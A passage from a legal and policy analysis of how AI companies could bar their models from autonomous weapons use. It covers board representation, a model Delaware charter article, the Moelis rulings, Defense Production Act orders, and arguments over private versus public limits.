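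Germany also protects some individual refusals without any special clause. In the 1980s a drug company dismissed doctors who refused to work on an anti-nausea drug because they feared armies would use it to keep soldiers fighting after a nuclear attack. The Federal Labour Court ruled in 1989 that an employer must take a serious conflict of conscience into account when it assigns work. The court left open the possibility of dismissal if the company had no other work for the doctors. The company could continue working on the drug.

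German employees can influence the decision itself through the supervisory board. Large German companies have a management board and a supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. Employees elect a third of the supervisory board in companies with more than 500 staff, and half in those with more than 2,000. In a stock corporation, the supervisory board can require its consent for specified types of transaction, which could include weapons contracts.

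On a board of 20, the ten employee representatives could block such a contract if one shareholder representative joined them. If the vote split ten to ten twice, the chair would have a tie-breaking vote, and the shareholders' side can choose the chair. If the board refused the contract, managers could also appeal to the shareholders, who can override the refusal with three-quarters of the votes cast. Employees may also favour military work. At Rheinmetall, employee representatives hold half the seats on the supervisory board, and many employees' jobs depend on weapons orders.

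A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that a seat in Google's ethics review, or even on Alphabet's board, could restore some of the staff's lost leverage. Union recognition in Britain would not provide either. Alphabet's staff would need the support of Page or Brin to elect a director of their own.

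## Writing a ban on autonomous weapons into a company's charter

A union can bargain over what happens to employees who refuse weapons work, but a corporate charter can forbid the work itself. Suppose the founders of a Delaware public benefit corporation that builds AI models want to rule out autonomous weapons aimed at people. Before they sell any shares to outsiders, they add this article to the charter:

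1. Neither the Company nor any business it controls or licenses shall supply AI that selects and engages human targets without human control.
2. Human control means that an identified person approves each attack, with enough time and information to refuse it.
3. The Company shall not supply AI for military use unless the contract forbids the use described in paragraph 1 and lets the Company's inspectors check.
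4. A panel appointed by the holder of the Class M share shall decide whether a use or contract breaks this article.
5. No amendment, merger, conversion, sale of assets or other transaction may remove this article, or free the Company's models from it, without 80% of all shareholder votes and the consent of the holder of the Class M share.

The Class M share pays no dividend. A trust holds it, and the company's employees elect the trustees.

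### What a charter may forbid

Section 102(a)(3) of the Delaware Code lets a company declare that its purpose is any lawful activity, "except for express limitations, if any". Paragraph 1 is such a limitation. Sections 102(b)(1) and 141(a) also let the charter limit the directors' powers.

The founders should use both kinds of limit because section 122 gives every company the power, "whether or not so provided" in its charter, to do any lawful business that its board finds to be "in aid of governmental authority". A board that wanted a weapons contract could make that finding and argue that paragraph 1 did not apply. The better reading is probably that a charter can still remove this power, even though it need not grant it. Adding a sentence to the article that forbids the directors to make such a finding for autonomous weapons would strengthen the founders' position.

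A charter cannot contradict Delaware's statutes or its settled public policy. Nothing in the state's company law obliges a business to sell weapons, so the ban should meet that requirement. The recent litigation over the investment bank Moelis & Company suggests that a charter can also take away decisions central to a board's job, which had been in doubt.

### The Moelis litigation

When the bank went public in 2014, it signed an agreement with its founder, Ken Moelis, that barred the board from taking 18 kinds of action without the approval of a business he controlled. These actions included adopting the annual budget, borrowing more than $20 million, and entering a new line of business that needed an investment of that size. A pension fund that owned shares sued, and in February 2024 the Court of Chancery ruled that the approval requirements, taken together, broke the board authority rule.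 The charter exception in section 141(a) did not apply because the requirements were in a contract rather than the charter.

The ruling unsettled other companies with similar agreements. It prompted the legislature to add section 122(18) later that year, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis* (2026). The section lets a company accept such restrictions by contract with its shareholders.

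The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the decision on 20 January 2026 (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*). The fund had sued too late, nearly ten years after the bank signed the agreement. The court therefore did not decide whether the restrictions were valid, and it did not discuss the new section in substance (Debevoise, 2026, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis*).

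The delay would not have mattered if the restrictions had been void, meaning they never had any legal effect. The Supreme Court held that they were at most voidable, meaning effective until someone successfully challenges them. It reasoned that Moelis could lawfully have put every one of the restrictions in its charter, which is useful to the founders.

J. Travis Laster, the trial judge whom the Supreme Court had reversed, worked out the consequences that June in *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc* (Laster (2026)). In his reading, the Supreme Court implicitly rejected the idea that boards have a core area of power that even a charter cannot regulate. How detailed the restrictions are does not matter either. If a charter can make a company's annual budget depend on its founder's consent, it can presumably rule out one use of AI.

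This is one judge's inference from a ruling that expressly did not decide validity. Moelis's restrictions also differed from a ban because someone could still approve the restricted actions. But the statute's reference to express limitations on a company's purposes separately supports the article, so it would probably survive even if Laster has read too much into the decision.

### A ban by contract

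The directors of an older company may support a ban that its shareholders would not vote for. Section 122(18) of the Delaware Code lets those directors use a contract instead. The company can agree with a current or prospective shareholder to "restrict or prohibit itself from taking actions specified in the contract", or to seek the consent of a named person or body before taking them. The board sets the minimum the company will accept in return.

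The directors could therefore sell one share to a trust and promise the trust that the company will not supply AI for autonomous targeting. A later board could not withdraw the promise by resolution. If the company broke the promise, the trust could sue for breach of contract without proving that any director had neglected a duty. Shareholders probably could not impose the same ban through a bylaw.

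A charter clause is still better protected than a contract with a trust. A court will not enforce the contract where it conflicts with the charter, and a hostile board might offer a large donation to the trust's favourite cause if the trust agreed to cancel the contract.

Directors may also want a fiduciary out, which AFSCME's bylaw lacked. Goosehead, the insurance company in Laster's case, agreed to one that its board does not fully control. Its founders can block various decisions, including some new lines of business, but the board may overrule them if it "reasonably" determines that its duties require it. The board must normally give the founders notice and a hearing first. As Laster points out, the founders can then ask a court whether the board's view was reasonable.

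### Repeal, merger and reincorporation

Paragraph 5 requires 80% of all votes, not just those cast, to change or repeal the article, so anyone who doesn't vote helps to keep the ban. If holders of 12% of the votes do not take part, opponents of repeal need only slightly more than 8% to defeat it.

The charter must also expressly require the trust's consent to repeal the weapons ban. The class vote in section 242 of the Delaware Code would not cover a repeal, because it protects only rights attached to the shares. Paragraph 5 therefore gives the Class M share an express right to refuse one. Once that right is in the charter, the statute protects it, because removing it would harm the class.

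The founders could instead give every employee a Class M share. But managers decide whom to hire and dismiss, and a company that wins defence contracts will attract people who want to work on them. Trustees who serve long, staggered terms would change more slowly than the workforce, though a bad one would be hard to remove.

A charter also takes time to change, which matters when a government sets a deadline. The Pentagon gave Anthropic three days. A Delaware company must normally give at least ten days' notice of a shareholder meeting, so its directors could not lawfully drop a charter ban by such a deadline. However, unless the charter forbids it, shareholders can act by written consent without a meeting, and a few founders with enough votes could remove the ban in an afternoon. To prevent this, the article containing the ban should require a shareholder meeting for any change to it.

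A merger is the classic way to get around a charter. In 1936 the Delaware courts voided a charter amendment that cancelled dividends owed to preferred shareholders. Four years later they allowed another company to reach the same result through a merger. The principle, as Laster explains it, is that a step a company takes under one section of the statute does not have to meet the requirements of another section, even if the result is the same.

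The directors could use that principle to merge the company into a shell whose charter says nothing about weapons. Section 251 of the Delaware Code requires the board to approve the merger agreement, and a simple majority of the voting shares can normally adopt it. Section 271 sets the same default for a sale of substantially all the company's assets. A majority can also normally convert the company into a Texas or Nevada corporation. Paragraph 5 names these transactions because Delaware's courts read special voting rights narrowly. In 1998 the state's supreme court upheld preferred shareholders' right to vote on a merger because their charter included the words "by merger, consolidation or otherwise".

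Licensing would be harder to police, since it needs no shareholder vote. A company can license a copy of its model to an independent defence contractor and keep everything it had before, so paragraph 1 covers businesses that the company "licenses" as well as those it controls. No wording would help if the company released a model for anyone to download.

### Who could sue, and what a court could order

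The law once treated an act beyond a company's powers as void, so an innocent customer could find that its contract was worthless. Section 124 of the Delaware Code now keeps such acts valid, but lets certain people challenge them:

- A shareholder can ask a court to stop the act.
- The company, or shareholders suing on its behalf, can claim its losses from the directors and officers responsible.
- The Attorney General can ask a court to stop the unauthorised business or dissolve the company.

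A shareholder needs only one share to seek an injunction under this section. Section 367 of the Delaware Code sets a much higher threshold for suits over the duty of a public benefit corporation's directors to balance competing interests. That threshold would not apply here because the article leaves the directors nothing to balance. The trust could sue as holder of the Class M share, but an employee without shares could not.

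The shareholder has the best chance of stopping a contract before the company signs it. After that, the Court of Chancery can cancel the contract only if every party to it is also a party to the lawsuit and the judge decides that canceling it would be fair. The judge may award the customer compensation for its losses, but not for the profits it expected. The United States ordinarily cannot be sued in a state court without its consent, so the court probably could not cancel a contract with the Pentagon unless the government agreed to take part. It could more easily cancel a sale to a private contractor that was building a weapon for the Pentagon.

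Section 124 does not impose that condition when the Attorney General sues. She could ask a court to stop the forbidden business, but she would have to be willing to interfere with the armed forces to enforce a company's charter.

Suing the directors for money would achieve little, because the law compensates the company for its losses and a weapons contract might be very profitable.

It is not entirely clear whether a trust could lose its challenge to a forbidden contract by waiting too long. In Moelis, the Supreme Court included acts "specifically prohibited" by a charter among those that are void, and a challenger's delay is no defense for a void act. But under section 124, acts beyond a company's powers remain valid. Until a court reconciles the two, a trust that discovers a forbidden contract should challenge it promptly.

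It would be better for the trust to know about the contract before anyone signs. Section 141(d) of the Delaware Code lets a charter give one class of shares its own director, and give that director extra votes. Suppose the trust's director has six votes on military contracts and the other six directors have one each. The other six can only tie her, so the contract fails without her support, but she cannot approve it alone. She could stop a contract without a lawsuit, though she would still owe duties to the whole company and could be wrong about the contract.

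### Deciding what human control means

The panel in paragraph 4 is based on section 102(d), which lets a charter provision depend on "a determination or action by any person or body", as long as the charter clearly explains the effect. The company's managers therefore do not have to judge their own contracts.

| Use of the company's AI | Result under the article |
|---|---|
| Shooting down incoming missiles | Allowed, because the target is not a person |
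| Listing suspected fighters for an officer who studies each case before ordering a strike | Allowed |
| Giving the same officer 60 names an hour to approve | The panel must decide whether a minute is enough |
| Sending a drone to find and attack fighters in an area that an officer has approved | Forbidden, because no one approves each attack |
| Improving a drone's navigation software | Probably allowed, unless the software also chooses or attacks the targets |

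The officer with 60 names is the hardest case, and perhaps the most realistic. *(Ir-)Responsible by Design*, by Dorsey, Schwarz and other specialists in international law, ethics and engineering, warns that people's moral agency tends to shrink when they work with AI that they treat as the authority. An officer could approve every name and still exercise very little judgment. Paragraph 2 requires "enough time and information to refuse", which gives the panel a standard to apply, but two reasonable panels could disagree about what is enough.

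Leaving the definition to the customer would be worse. Dorsey and colleagues quote the reported wording of OpenAI's Pentagon contract, which bars its system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". The Pentagon could change what the contract forbids by changing its own policy. The panel would also need information that only people with security clearances may see. Since the government grants clearances, it could influence who sits on the panel.

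### Breaches on a classified network

A ban on a use is hard to enforce if the supplier cannot see how the customer uses its product. Dorsey and colleagues cite a *Wall Street Journal* report that Anthropic's model played a role in the American strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026. One strike in that war hit a school in the town of Minab and killed about 120 children, according to Newsweek. Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision in such strikes, but that he did not know whether Claude had been used in the Minab strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*. If the chief executive does not know how the model was used, a shareholder with one share has little hope of proving a breach.

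In *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, Gantt (2026) thinks Anthropic almost certainly cannot monitor the Pentagon's use of Claude in some classified settings. He also expects federal courts to be deeply reluctant to stop a president from using AI in military operations. The government could make a lawsuit even harder by claiming the evidence was a state secret.

Paragraph 3 avoids some of this difficulty by regulating contracts as well as use. A director, or a panel member with clearance, can read a contract and see whether it forbids autonomous targeting and allows inspections. Signing Google's April 2026 agreement, as reported, would have violated the article, because the agreement allows any lawful government purpose and gives Google no veto. OpenAI's reported wording would probably fail as well, since it forbids less than paragraph 1.

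Even Anthropic's terms, which ruled out fully autonomous weapons, might not satisfy the article if the company had no way to check compliance. Few armed forces would let a supplier's inspectors read the records of their operations. The article would therefore keep the company off most classified networks, even for work it was never meant to forbid, such as translation and logistics. Founders who want to do that work could drop the inspections and accept that they might never learn of a breach, or they could allow only narrow models on such networks, as Turner's framework does.

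### An order under the Defense Production Act

No charter can protect a company from a valid federal order. The Defense Production Act lets the President require companies to accept defence orders and fill them ahead of others, although most of its powers expire unless Congress renews them. Willful disobedience is a crime. The Act also protects a company from damages claims for complying.

The Act's reach is less clear. It clearly applies to a factory that already makes steel plate and can deliver it to the army first. Under the regulations, however, a supplier may reject an order for something it does not supply. A company with a charter ban could argue that it has never offered AI for autonomous weapons, and that retraining a model or removing its safeguards would mean creating a new product. The government could reply that it wants the same general-purpose model other customers get, without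 the restrictions. If a court accepted that, the ban would fail wherever the company's ordinary models were good enough to use in a weapon.

The founders should add an exception for orders the company is legally required to obey. The doctors who campaigned against napalm at Dow accepted that they would have to do the same. The founders could limit the exception to formal written orders and require the directors to challenge any such order in court before obeying it, so that a board could not treat a threatening phone call as legal compulsion.

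The ban would still affect the negotiation. The Pentagon threatened Anthropic with the Act and then designated it a supply-chain risk, hoping that its managers would give in. Managers bound by the article could not give in on their own, so the government would gain less by threatening them. It would have to issue an order that a judge could review, or persuade the trustees and the holders of 80% of the votes.

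### Should elected governments draw the line?

Gantt, a Harvard law student, agrees with Anthropic's red lines but objects to Anthropic drawing them. In his view, restrictions on the armed forces are public policy, and citizens cannot vote out a company's directors. He also fears private limits weaken the demand for public ones, because if the Pentagon had quietly accepted Anthropic's terms, no one would have protested and no legislator would have held a hearing.

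Part of Gantt's case is about contracts that managers can quietly revise. That part is weaker against a charter, which is public, and this one would take a large shareholder vote to change. The article also restricts only what one company will sell to the armed forces, not what they may do. Congress can still fund a different supplier or pass a law that overrides the ban, and Gantt accepts that companies may legally set such terms. His worry about complacency is harder to answer, because a public that trusts a company's charter may see less need for a law.

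The law would also have to cover autonomous weapons. O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, proposes that Congress ban AI by default in the government functions most open to abuse, and then vote on each system the President wants to use there. Officials who wilfully broke the ban, and suppliers who wilfully helped them, would face penalties. This would give elected representatives the decision Gantt wants them to have. But O'Keefe's examples are criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments at home, so the ban might not cover autonomous weapons in a foreign war.

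People in the places where such weapons would be used have no vote in American elections either. Dorsey and colleagues call for binding international rules, rather than leaving the decision to the US government or American companies. In the meantime, they see a company's limits as an extra precaution that cannot replace a state's duty to review new weapons.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, take the opposite view from Gantt. They think the trouble with private limits is that almost nobody has the power to enforce them. Ethics reviews document the risks of military AI, but institutions go ahead anyway. The paper proposes "institutional veto power", a protected authority to stop the transfer or deployment of research, but not the research itself or its publication.

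Triggers set in advance would include credible signs of military integration, surveillance aimed at marginalised groups, and violations of international law. A group would decide, and there would be an appeals procedure and protection against retaliation. Civil rights advocates and people from the affected communities would have as much power as the technical experts. Universities could start by rewriting their contracts, and funders by attaching conditions to grants.

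The charter article borrows the central idea by letting its panel make a binding decision. But "military integration" would cover logistics and missile defence as well as autonomous weapons, so a veto on that ground would settle a much larger political question. It is also unclear who could speak for a community that a future war might affect. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that hostile interests might capture the veto. Gantt's objection is stronger against this veto than against a company that declines to sell one kind of weapon.

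### A fixed rule may turn out to be wrong

Suppose an enemy jams all communications during an invasion, and the defenders could save a town by letting their drones choose which soldiers to attack. The article would forbid the company to supply the software, so a rule written years earlier by people who had not foreseen the situation could cost lives. Amodei has himself suggested that autonomous weapons may prove critical to national defence.

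O'Keefe makes a similar point about legislation. No one can write rules for every situation an AI system might face, and it is much easier to judge a particular system than to specify a good one in advance. On this reasoning, the founders could replace the charter's ban with a requirement for the trust's consent. The trustees could then approve a carefully tested system for a particular country's defence. The government and the company's managers would have to persuade the trustees, who might have to decide during a war, using information they could not check.

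Narrow wording reduces the drawbacks of a firm rule. The article permits defence against missiles and unmanned drones, where a human is most likely to be too slow. The founders could also require the board to put the article to a vote every five years, with the ban staying in place unless the usual 80% and the trustees agreed to change it. That would force a regular debate without giving the directors an easy way to drop the ban.

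The article is meant to be somewhat firm. Dorsey and colleagues criticise Anthropic for basing its position mainly on how unreliable current models are. Paragraph 1 bases the ban on human control, however accurate the machine is. If the founders object only to mistakes, they should write an accuracy standard instead and expect the ban to end when a model meets it.

### Rivals may supply what one company refuses

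Palantir took over Google's work on Project Maven, and OpenAI announced its Pentagon agreement on the day Anthropic's deadline ran out. A ban at one company may therefore change little except which company earns the money. It could even make the weapons worse if the company that refuses is the most careful one.

Competition can weaken a company's other promises. Gantt quotes Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, on why the company weakened its policy for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. Kaplan said that unilateral commitments did not make sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". A charter ban would be harder to drop than a policy, but investors might pay less for the shares and engineers might leave for a faster-growing company.

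Sahoo and colleagues include a small mathematical model of this problem. Each organisation chooses how much restraint to show, from 0 to 1. If its own restraint is *r* and its rivals' average restraint is *s*, its payoff with the paper's default numbers is

0.8(1 − *r*)*s* + 0.3*r* − 0.6*r*²

The terms stand for the business an organisation wins by holding back less, the prestige it earns from restraint, and the cost of that restraint. Its best level of restraint is *r* = (0.3 − 0.8*s*)/1.2, where *s* is its rivals' average restraint, or zero if the formula gives a negative number. When rivals show no restraint, the organisation chooses 0.25. When their average reaches 0.375, it chooses none, because they have left so much business for it to take. If every organisation responds this way, they all settle at 0.15.

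In this model, one company's ban makes its rivals less restrained. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from data. The model cannot show that a veto would work, because it assumes that restraint rises to whatever level the veto requires. But it is a good illustration of the objection that a ban binding one company does not remove the reward for the others.

Replacing a supplier can be hard. If only two or three companies have models good enough for a task, losing one puts the others in a stronger position to ask for limits of their own. A refusal can also delay a project or raise its cost. Some founders would want the ban even if it changed nothing on the battlefield, because they do not want to build such weapons themselves.

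Founders who do care mainly about the outcome could make their ban conditional. A charter provision can depend on what other people do, so the ban could take effect only when three named competitors had adopted an equivalent one. No company would then have to give up the business alone. But each might wait for the others, and competitors who negotiated the arrangement together could face a claim that they had illegally agreed not to deal with a customer.
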